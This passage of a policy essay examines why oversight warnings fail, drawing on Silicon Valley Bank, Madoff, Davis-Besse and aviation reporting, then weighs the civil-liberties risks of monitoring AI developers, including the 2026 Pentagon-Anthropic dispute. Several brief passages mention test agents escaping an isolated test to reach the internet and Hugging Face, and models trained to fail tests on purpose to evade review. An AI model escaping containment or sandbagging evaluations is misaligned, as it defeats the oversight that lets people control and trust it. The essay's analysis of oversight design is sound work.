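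Wohlstetter used "signal" for evidence that points to the real danger and "noise" for evidence that points elsewhere or nowhere. People can easily tell the two apart once they know what happened, but beforehand the same fact could be either. For example, if Larkfield, the invented AI developer, stopped publishing its hacking scores, that would be a signal if its model had become dangerous, but noise if the test had just become too easy.

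Collecting more information usually adds both reports that matter and reports that don't. Suppose an official receives 1,000 reports, of which 10 matter, and has time to read 100. If she can't tell which ones matter, she will on average read one of the 10. If her office collects 2,000 reports, of which 20 matter, she will still on average read one that matters.

### Betts on the people who decide

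In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the main cause of major intelligence failures was the psychology of leaders, who often heard correct estimates and dismissed them. He therefore thought that better sorting of warnings would not be enough, and he doubted that governments could prevent such failures by reorganising their agencies.

Betts's evidence included the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel. Reforms proposed in Israel afterwards included a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, more independence for civilian intelligence and a central evaluation unit. Betts pointed out that the United States had already tried an equivalent of each and had still failed to foresee the same war.

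Betts considered most other remedies mixed blessings. Analysts who always describe the worst case will raise many false alarms, and a devil's advocate is easy to ignore because everyone knows that his job is to argue against the prevailing view. Leaders also have little time. Betts worked briefly as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, and even in that role he never managed to read all the intelligence relevant to his work.

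Scholars mostly study disasters, so it is hard to test how often leaders are to blame. If a country prepares for an attack and the enemy calls it off, the warning succeeded but looks like a false alarm. In a later book, discussed in FAS's *In Print* (2007), Betts still thought that even the best intelligence systems would have big failures, and he recommended small reforms over radical ones.

*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) separates three questions, each a matter of degree: whether analysts understand the threat in time, whether their warning reaches the right people, and whether those people are willing to listen. Reorganising an agency may help warnings reach the right people, but it won't help much if those people have stopped believing them.

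### How false alarms use up attention

False alarms are a good reason to stop believing warnings. Suppose a government assesses ten AI developers every quarter, which makes 1,000 assessments in 25 years. A serious danger is present in 1% of them. The warning system catches 90% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe quarters. The chance that an alarm is real is then

*(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.154*,

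or about 15%. The system is fairly accurate, but safe quarters are so common that most alarms come from them.

| | Dangerous quarters | Safe quarters | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assessments | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Alarms | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Alarms that an independent second check confirms | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| The same, if the second check repeats half of the false alarms | 8.1 | 24.8 | 25% |

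The official in charge would receive an alarm about every five months. Her first five alarms would take about two years to arrive, and there is a 43% chance that all of them would be false. If she began to ignore every second alarm, the government would respond to 45% of dangers instead of 90%, even though its warning system worked as well as before.

Israel's commanders thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than they did that October, but no attack came in May. According to Betts, David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost so much credibility as a result that he could no longer argue effectively with his intelligence officers in October, when he was right.

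An official can also have an excellent record by dismissing every warning. Betts quotes a retired British Foreign Office researcher who reputedly denied every prediction of war between 1903 and 1950 and "was only wrong twice". He was right in about 96% of years, but he missed both world wars.

A second check greatly reduces this problem. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, the official would see a confirmed alarm only about once every two and a half years, and about three-quarters of these alarms would be real. At $1 million each, the checks would cost about $2.3 million a year. But the second check has to use different evidence, because if it only repeats the first test, it will probably repeat many of the mistakes.

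The second check would also wrongly clear one in ten of the real dangers that the first had caught. After a negative result, the overseer should therefore return the developer to routine monitoring but not treat the danger as ruled out.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover fully. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion. California closed the bank the next day.

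The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, from its April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, put the first blame on the bank's directors and managers. But the Fed was the bank's main federal supervisor, and its examiners had known about many of the problems for more than a year.

| Date | What supervisors learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | The bank had six weaknesses in how it planned for withdrawals | Recorded the findings but put off lowering its grade for governance |
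| May 2022 | Its board, risk management and internal audit were inadequate | Recorded three urgent findings |
| August 2022 | By the end of the month, its own stress test showed it about $18 billion short of the cash it might need within 30 days | Lowered the governance grade on the 17th, but did not change their view of its cash position |
| October 2022 | It had changed the test's assumptions, which reduced its apparent needs by about $13 billion | Planned to examine the changes in 2023 |
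| December 2022 | Its clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | Sent a memo to senior officials |

The memo of 1 December, sent 99 days before the bank failed, warned that the bank could take large losses if withdrawals forced it to sell its bonds. It reached people with power: a deputy director at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and three senior supervisors in San Francisco.

The supervisors were slow mainly because they wanted more proof. In November 2021, the new team considered a lower grade for governance, but an earlier team had called the bank satisfactory only months before, and officials decided they didn't yet have enough support for a change. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* says supervisors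 also treated the bank's profits as an offset to its poor risk management.

The most important warnings were also mixed in with many others. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings, three times the average for similar banks, according to RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). About half concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers. Six were about access to cash, and only one was about interest rates. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners had not ranked their findings or focused them on the risks that destroyed the bank.

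The Fed was judging its own work with hindsight, and its reviewers admitted they couldn't say exactly how much the pressure from policymakers had mattered. A separate review by the Fed's inspector general, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), also criticised supervisors for failing to adapt as the bank grew and for paying too little attention to rising interest rates.

Earlier action would have given supervisors more time, though it might not have saved the bank. Supervisors lowered the bank's grade in August 2022, which created a presumption that they would take enforcement action, but they were still drafting an agreement when the bank failed 205 days later. If they had lowered the grade in November 2021 and taken a full year to complete the agreement, they would still have had about four months to enforce it.

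### Madoff

The New York financier Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from new ones. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed.

The inspector general of the SEC (2009) investigated how the agency, which regulates American securities markets, had missed Bernard Madoff's fraud. The SEC had received six substantial complaints since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. The inspector general concluded that the complaints contained "more than ample information" to justify a thorough inquiry (quoted in ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Inspector General Report*, 2009).

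The best complaints came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst whose employer had asked him to copy Madoff's strategy. In 2005, he sent the SEC about 30 reasons for suspicion under the title "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". One was that Madoff's strategy would have required more options contracts than existed in the whole market. The SEC hardly faced Wohlstetter's problem of separating signals from noise, because Markopolos had already done it.

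The SEC could also have easily checked what Madoff owned with the Depository Trust Company, a central record-keeper for American shares. On one day in January 2005, one fund that invested through Madoff supposedly had about $2.5 billion in shares of large American companies, but the depository's records showed that his firm held less than $18 million of such shares. In 2006, Madoff gave investigators his account number there and expected them to catch him, but they never checked whether he had made the trades.

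The SEC's staff failed to act on warnings about Madoff for several ordinary reasons. Many were inexperienced, and their examinations concentrated on whether he was illegally trading ahead of his customers, a smaller offence that they understood better. One team drafted a letter asking for independent trading data but didn't send it, because the data would have taken too long to analyse. Offices in Washington and New York were examining Madoff at the same time and didn't know it until he told one of them. The inspector general found no evidence that improper connections with Madoff had influenced the staff.

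Betts's argument doesn't fit this case very well, because the staff never produced a correct estimate for senior officials to reject. The staff mostly asked the suspect for explanations and accepted the answers. An AI overseer could make the same mistake by asking a developer why a test agent reached the internet and accepting the answer without checking the logs.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

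On 5 March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found by chance that acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the hole covered 20 to 30 square inches and went through more than six and a half inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel liner, which was not designed to hold the pressure, remained in place. Researchers for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later estimated that the liner might have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

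The NRC and the industry had considered this danger in 1993 but thought it unlikely because they expected operators to notice a leak before it did much damage, as *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* explains. People at Davis-Besse did notice that rust and acid were clogging air filters so quickly that staff had to change them every day or two instead of about once a month. In 2000, the NRC's resident inspector saw a picture of rust and acid on the lid (reproduced in GAO, 2004), but NRC inspectors had little training in what such deposits could mean.

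In August 2001, after inspectors found cracked nozzles at some nuclear plants, the NRC asked the plants most vulnerable to cracking to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it next refuelled the reactor. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but the agency dropped the order and agreed to let the reactor run until 16 February 2002.

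The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, and that concern about FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced the delay. The company had also misled the NRC. In 2006, it admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements about the plant's condition, and it paid $28 million.

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (September 2002) concluded that the damage to the reactor's lid had been preventable and that the agency had failed to combine information it already had. The task force's working notes, in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), describe similar problems inside the plant. Several people helped clean the lid without raising concerns, and one problem report from 1996 went unresolved for so long that it became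 one of the ten oldest.

Senior managers accepted all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. One of those managers was Samuel Collins, whose office had agreed to the February date. A reviewer from outside the agency might have asked harder questions about that decision.

### Consensus, deference and fear

In all three cases, individual employees had reasons to hesitate. David Beim looked for such reasons with eight senior officers of the New York Fed in his 2009 study of its supervision before the financial crisis.

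Beim's report on the New York Fed found that officers deferred to their superiors as in an army, and that departments kept knowledge to themselves. Staff were often afraid to speak up, and the demand for consensus was so strong that ideas got "vetted to death". One supervisor said he had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job. Senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). The report became public only because a commission investigating the financial crisis obtained it and put it online.

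Beim (2014) told the Senate in *Testimony of David O. Beim* that employees get ahead by agreeing with their managers. He also blamed two familiar sources of capture, the hope of a job at a bank and dependence on bankers' explanations. When Beim worked at Bankers Trust around 1980, New York Fed officials asked him to explain swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. After he had spent several hours explaining them, the officials still understood swaps much less well than the bankers did. He thinks a confrontational supervisor gets the facts a bank must provide but loses this kind of help.

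Beim worked mainly with senior insiders at one institution, so his study can't show how common these problems are elsewhere. But the Fed's 2023 review also found that supervisors in San Francisco had spent too long gathering evidence and seeking consensus. Beim's explanation helps explain this delay. A supervisor who downgrades a healthy bank has to defend that decision to her colleagues and the bank, but if she waits with everyone else and the bank fails, they share the blame.

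He recommended rewarding officers for disagreement, which is difficult in practice. Carmen Segarra, an outspoken examiner whom the New York Fed assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011, lost her job after seven months. She said her managers had pressed her to change a critical finding, but the New York Fed rejected her account.

### Near-miss reports in aviation

American aviation has made it much safer for employees to report problems. On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, partly because its crew had misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instruction and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

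The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its analysts remove names from the reports and send warnings of urgent hazards to people who can fix them. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

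NASA has since received more than two million reports, which have helped officials correct confusing charts, procedures and equipment. Deaths on American airlines have fallen greatly since the 1970s, but better aircraft, training and collision warnings also contributed, so nobody can say how many lives the reports saved. The reports do show that many employees will disclose their own mistakes if they trust the recipient.

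Even with reporting, the FAA did not act on every danger. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

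### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Aviation provides the best evidence for protecting people who speak up, and also shows the limits of that protection. Protecting them can bring an official more warnings, but if she already has too many to check, she may become less likely to respond to the one that matters. An AI office that copied NASA's aviation reporting system would need enough analysts to sort reports of near misses as well as collect them.

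A duty to reply makes it harder to leave a warning unanswered. The NTSB can't enforce its recommendations, but the law requires the Department of Transportation to answer each one it receives within 90 days, in writing, and to explain any refusal. The NTSB says recipients of all kinds have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. That rate is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the duty caused it, since the NTSB may avoid proposing changes it expects recipients to reject. At Silicon Valley Bank, a similar rule would at least have required a written answer to the December memo before the bank failed.

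The evidence for naming one decision-maker is weaker. Four senior officials received the December memo, so each could reasonably have expected another to respond. But at Davis-Besse, it was clear which office had to decide, and that office chose to let the reactor run. A named official is more useful if she also has to record why she is waiting and what new evidence would change her mind.

Preset triggers, which require a particular response when something measurable happens, reduce overseers' need for courage. Since 1991, American law has required regulators to take over or close most banks within 90 days if their capital falls to 2% of assets or less. The results have been mixed. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that the system had not prevented heavy losses in the financial crisis, because a bank's capital usually falls only after other problems have become serious.

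The Silicon Valley Bank case revealed two more weaknesses. A downgrade was supposed to trigger enforcement, but supervisors chose when to downgrade the bank and had no deadline for finishing the enforcement agreement. The bank also reduced the shortfall in its stress test by changing the assumptions. A good trigger needs an early sign of trouble that the company can't easily manipulate, a deadline, and a first response modest enough for officials to accept many false alarms.

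For AI, the sign might be an agent that reaches the internet from a test meant to be isolated. The developer would have to stop the test until someone outside the test team had read the logs and approved a restart. Under that rule, OpenAI would have stopped its test no later than 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. The reviewer might still have missed the agents' message board, but the test team could not have decided on its own to continue.

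## Civil liberties and the abuse of monitoring powers

An official who can stop a developer's test can also stop it for a bad reason, such as punishing a critic or helping a competitor. The information that monitoring produces also creates risks, which differ for developers, their employees and the people who use their models.

### Companies, employees and users

Developers mainly fear losing trade secrets and suffering retaliation from an administration they have annoyed. Their employees want to criticise a decision in a chat channel, or join a political group, without the government recording it. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and few of them know who could read the logs.

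Employees and users can't rely on the company to protect them. It may cite users' privacy to keep an embarrassing record from officials, or hand over users' conversations to stay on good terms with the government.

| Kind of monitoring | Companies | Employees | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and data-centre reports | Reveal plans for future models | Little effect | Little effect |
| Tests of unreleased models | Reveal products and their weaknesses | Little effect | Little effect |
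| Internal safety reports | Reveal secrets and possible evidence for lawsuits | May name staff or record their opinions | Affected if an incident involved them |
| Resident examiners and embedded evaluators | Reveal almost everything | Expose private messages and disagreements | Affected if examiners can open the logs |
| Access to user logs | May drive customers away | Little effect | Exposes health, politics, religion and much else |

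Most proposals for proactive monitoring concern models and companies, and would work without officials reading ordinary conversations. Examiners are harder to confine to relevant material, because the chat channel where an engineer mentions an escaped agent may also contain her opinion of the president.

User logs carry the greatest risk. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, testified to Congress for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. He pointed out that Americans' privacy used to depend partly on how much work it took to follow one person. A language model can now combine someone's web visits, social-media activity and phone location to work out which mosque they attend. A chatbot log might make that inference unnecessary, because the user may have mentioned the mosque in conversation.

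### Telegrams, watch lists and the 1978 law

Critics of monitoring often cite Project SHAMROCK. In August 1945, the US Army asked the three main international telegraph companies to keep supplying copies of telegrams, as they had during the war. The companies' lawyers doubted that this was legal, but their executives agreed after officials assured them they would not be prosecuted. After its creation in 1952, the NSA took over the project, which no court had approved.

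At first, the government mainly wanted foreign governments' coded messages. In the 1960s, telegrams began to arrive on magnetic tape, which computers could search for names. Other agencies gave the NSA names of Americans to look for, and its watch list came to include civil-rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. By the early 1970s, NSA analysts were selecting about 150,000 messages a month. The secretary of defense ended the project in May 1975, while Congress was investigating the intelligence agencies.

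The Senate's investigation, led by Frank Church of Idaho, found abuses under presidents of both parties. The CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters. The FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation. The Internal Revenue Service, a civilian agency that collects information from almost everyone, had opened files on more than 11,000 people and groups because of their politics rather than their taxes. The Church Committee also found that programmes tended to grow beyond their original purpose. (Documents declassified in 2013 showed that Church himself had been on the NSA's watch list.)

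Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government now generally had to persuade a special court that the person was probably an agent of a foreign power. The court could not reach that conclusion about an American solely because of lawful speech or protest.

A later addition to the law, Section 702, lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* reports that the NSA had almost 350,000 such targets in 2025. The NSA also collects the messages of Americans who write to these targets, and the FBI has run millions of searches for Americans in databases containing this material. The special court found "persistent and widespread" violations of the rules on these searches,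 including searches for political donors and people arrested during protests.

The arrangement for frontier AI in 2026 resembles SHAMROCK in some ways, because a few companies cooperate with the NSA under an agreement the public can't read. But the companies are sharing models, which don't contain records of users' conversations. SHAMROCK became much more dangerous to Americans when searching became easier, and language models are making it easier still. Congress should therefore settle whether officials can ask for user logs before any agency routinely receives them.

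### What American law lets officials demand

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho contractor refused to let a federal safety inspector into his workplace without a warrant, and the Supreme Court agreed with him. But the inspector could get a warrant without suspecting him of anything, by showing a judge that a neutral plan had selected the business for inspection.

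The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it allowed police to inspect a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a law meant to catch car thieves. Such a law must serve a substantial government interest, depend on unannounced inspections to work, and limit when, where and what officials may inspect. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to extend the exception to hotels, whose guest registers the police could read on demand. It said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol, guns, mining and junkyards. Hotels must have a chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before they hand over their records.

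A court would probably not add AI development to the four industries the Supreme Court has recognized as closely regulated, at least until Congress creates a licensing system. That would rule out most surprise visits without a warrant, but few monitoring proposals depend on those. Officials can usually demand records in writing instead. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency can ask for records "even just because it wants assurance" that a company is obeying the law, provided the agency has legal authority for the demand and the records are relevant. The case gives proactive monitoring a firmer legal basis than its critics sometimes suggest.

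People have much less protection for records that a company holds about them. For decades, the Supreme Court let officials obtain bank records and lists of dialled numbers without a warrant, reasoning that customers had shared them voluntarily. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited that rule. The Court held that the FBI had needed a warrant to obtain 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone-location records because they revealed so much about his life. Conversations with a chatbot can reveal more than location records do, but the Court kept the older rule for ordinary business records and expressly declined to rule on collection for national security.

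The First Amendment restricts what the government can make a company say. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required some pregnancy centres to tell clients about state-funded abortions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of another California law, under which social-media companies had to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the state was making companies take positions on controversial subjects. Requiring a company to report a count of chips does not make it take such a position, but requiring its opinion on whether a model might cause a catastrophe comes closer to doing so. Legislators would therefore be safer asking for test results and incident logs.

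Freedom of association could protect employees from broad monitoring. California once required charities to give the state their major donors' names in confidence, but it accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the filings online. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which later opposed the 2024 compute rule, challenged the requirement. The Supreme Court struck it down in 2021 because the state collected the names from every charity but rarely used them. A demand for all of a developer's staff messages might fail for a similar reason.

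Trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to compensate their owners for destroying their value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the Environmental Protection Agency's use and disclosure of its safety data. The Supreme Court held that the company might deserve compensation for data it had submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality, but not for data it submitted after Congress changed the law, because the company knew the new terms when it applied to sell its products. A new AI law could therefore require developers to submit trade secrets, but officials would need to honor any confidentiality the law guaranteed.

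The table applies these limits to three demands.

| Limit | Compute records | Internal safety reports | User logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches: *Barlow's*, *Burger*, *Patel* | A written demand is probably enough if the company can object first | The same, but surprise inspections would probably need a warrant | The company can object first, and users may have a separate claim |
| Records held by others: *Carpenter* | Little protection, even if a cloud provider holds them | Little protection for company files; more for employees' personal accounts | A strong argument that officials need a warrant for an identified user |
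| Compelled speech: *NIFLA*, *X Corp.* | A weak objection, because the answers are factual | A stronger objection if officials demand opinions on disputed risks | A weak objection, because the records already exist |
| Trade secrets: *Monsanto* | Confidential filing is probably fine | Publication after a promise of secrecy could require compensation | The logs may contain customers' secrets as well as the developer's |

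European privacy law protects employees and users more directly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, anyone who collects personal data needs a legal basis and a specific purpose, and may collect only what that purpose requires. The European Commission must follow similar rules. A demand from a foreign authority doesn't by itself justify sending European data abroad, so a developer that gave American officials the conversations of users in Paris might break European law. In 2020, the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on transatlantic data transfers, partly because of Section 702. Reporting a total of FLOP would raise none of these problems because it contains no personal data.

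### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Most of these limits rest on the assumption that officials want information for an honest purpose. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 gave developers reason to doubt that. The dispute was over a contract that let the Pentagon use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the government's dispute with Anthropic. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to allow "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel its services as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President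 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue.

Judge Rita Lin blocked these measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. In it, he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies' AI models.

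Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a parallel designation under a different law. It ruled two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

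Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deception and sabotage but not a contractor that openly enforced limits on its product. She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

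The rulings conflict less about the statutes than they seem to, because the law in the Washington case defines a supply chain risk more broadly. They clearly differ about motive. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, whereas the Washington judges concluded that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term. The courts also disagreed about whether the matter was urgent enough for the Pentagon to act before hearing Anthropic's objections.

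On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

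The government and its allies reject the charge of retaliation. Michael called Lin's March ruling "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Thayer (2026) defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says the military faces real uncertainty if an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

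That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do. It doesn't explain why a contractor that makes boots should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

The dispute matters for monitoring partly because Michael is also designing the Super Intelligence Force's system for incident reports. Anthropic would be reporting its failures to the official who treated its public criticism as evidence of a security risk. The file behind the designation also included a long essay on AI by Amodei and an interview he gave to the New York Times. A developer that knows this may write less candid reports, even if the law protects its trade secrets well.

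A company's employees may also say less about the dangers of AI. In Lin's court, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about those dangers. Some advocates of government oversight also sided with Anthropic. Dean Ball, who with Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating whole companies instead of single models, joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

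### White House control of the testing centre

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is supposed to give technical judgements that don't depend on which developers the president likes. In October, the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that they would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official mentioned coordination problems when explaining the plan.

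Two former officials, who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions, said in the Associated Press's November account that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article, which ABC News republished as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In April, one director had lost the job within days of getting it, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year.

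Critics told the AP that the White House might change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI. In a statement, it pointed to the new Super Intelligence Force and the study of AI risks that Trump had commissioned.

Both sides could be right. The Office of Financial Research kept its distance from the regulators who could act, and they often ignored it. No public evidence shows that the White House has changed a CAISI test result. But if the centre published its results, outsiders could compare them with the administration's decisions, which they can't do now.

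### Objections to secret standards

The June 2026 executive order relies on a classified threshold and an unpublished framework. Guariglia's testimony concerns national-security secrecy in general, but it applies to the order too. He argues that officials classify too much and protect too much of what companies call confidential. When an agency uses a company's AI, the two kinds of secrecy can combine, leaving Congress, auditors and anyone harmed by a mistake unable to learn what happened. He wants a law on classification that would give Congress more access.

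Guariglia also objects to agencies keeping software flaws secret so that they can use them for spying. The NSA did this with the flaw exploited by its hacking tool EternalBlue. Attackers later obtained the tool, and in 2017 it helped spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. An agency that tests unreleased models for hacking ability will see many new flaws and have more opportunities to keep them secret. Guariglia argues that AI has weakened the case for secrecy, because others will soon find the same flaws. It would help to require the NSA to report any flaw it finds while testing a developer's model to whoever can fix it.

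*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, is more concerned with who controls the tests. It notes that CISA had lost a third of its staff and that the NSA had gone through a politically motivated purge of its leaders. The order didn't specify who would decide if the government and a developer disagreed. Some developers had also made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions. The institute adds that the administration's allies deny any link between the Pentagon quarrel and the June order against Anthropic's models. It wants Congress to set up an independent testing authority.

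In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects secrecy to reinforce itself. Once important information is classified, he argues, intelligence agencies can say that only they know enough to make the decisions, and nobody else can check that claim. He expects officials to act without malice, reacting to one real danger after another and keeping some of the control they gain each time. He recommends using outside evaluators, keeping civilian agencies involved, and passing a law soon.

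There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. If developers knew the exact test questions, they could train a model to fail on purpose to escape review. Publishing a detailed test of hacking skills might also help hackers. But the government could still publish what kinds of ability it tests, who decides, how long a decision takes and how a developer can appeal, just as an examination board can publish its syllabus and marking rules while keeping the questions secret.

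Without public rules, officials can treat similar companies differently and nobody can tell. Suppose they block one developer's model for scoring 62 on a secret test, but let a rival release one that scored 64. The first developer can't complain of unfairness if it never learns the threshold or the other score.

### Whether waiting for harm is safer

The events of 2026 give little reason to think that reactive enforcement would avoid these dangers, even though officials would know less and have fewer chances to intervene. The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk without needing a monitoring programme, on a record that Lin called "slim". In June, Commerce took two of Anthropic's models offline after a tip from another company. State attorneys general can also choose defendants for political reasons.

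Lawsuits can also expose users' conversations. In 2025, a federal magistrate judge hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. She later ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million logs with identifying details removed. None of those users had done anything wrong, and hardly any knew about the case. A rule requiring developers to report their compute use would have intruded on them far less.

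Earlier oversight can even protect a company. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic and had cleared it for top-secret work. Lin relied partly on that history to reject the claim that the company was untrustworthy. If an independent examiner had also kept a record of Anthropic's security, the government would have found it harder to invent a risk.

Continuous monitoring makes it easier for a hostile official to find a pretext. Suppose an honest developer makes 1,000 decisions a year that officials might examine, and 1% of them would look like violations to someone determined to find fault. If only 20 become public, there is an 82% chance that the official finds nothing to use. If he can examine all 1,000, he will find about ten apparent violations. He can then enforce the rules strictly against one company and ignore the same faults at its competitors.

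Reactive powers can do as much damage as monitoring powers when officials abuse them, but monitoring gives officials more opportunities for abuse. The best protection is to limit what the officials who can punish a company can see, and to require them to treat similar companies alike.

### Safeguards

The most dependable safeguard for users is to leave their conversations with the developer. An overseer who wants to know how often a chatbot encourages self-harm can have the developer search the conversations and report the total, then check a small sample on the developer's premises with names removed. Investigators who need a particular person's conversations can get a warrant.

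When agencies do keep personal data, they need to delete it on a fixed date, with few exceptions. Under Section 702, they must generally delete Americans' information after five years, but can keep it longer if a senior official says in writing that it serves an intelligence need. Just Security warns that a language model could write such justifications faster than any official could read them. The model could also identify people whose names analysts had hidden. Removing names therefore protects people less than it did ten years ago, so an AI overseer should delete even anonymous samples once it has checked them.

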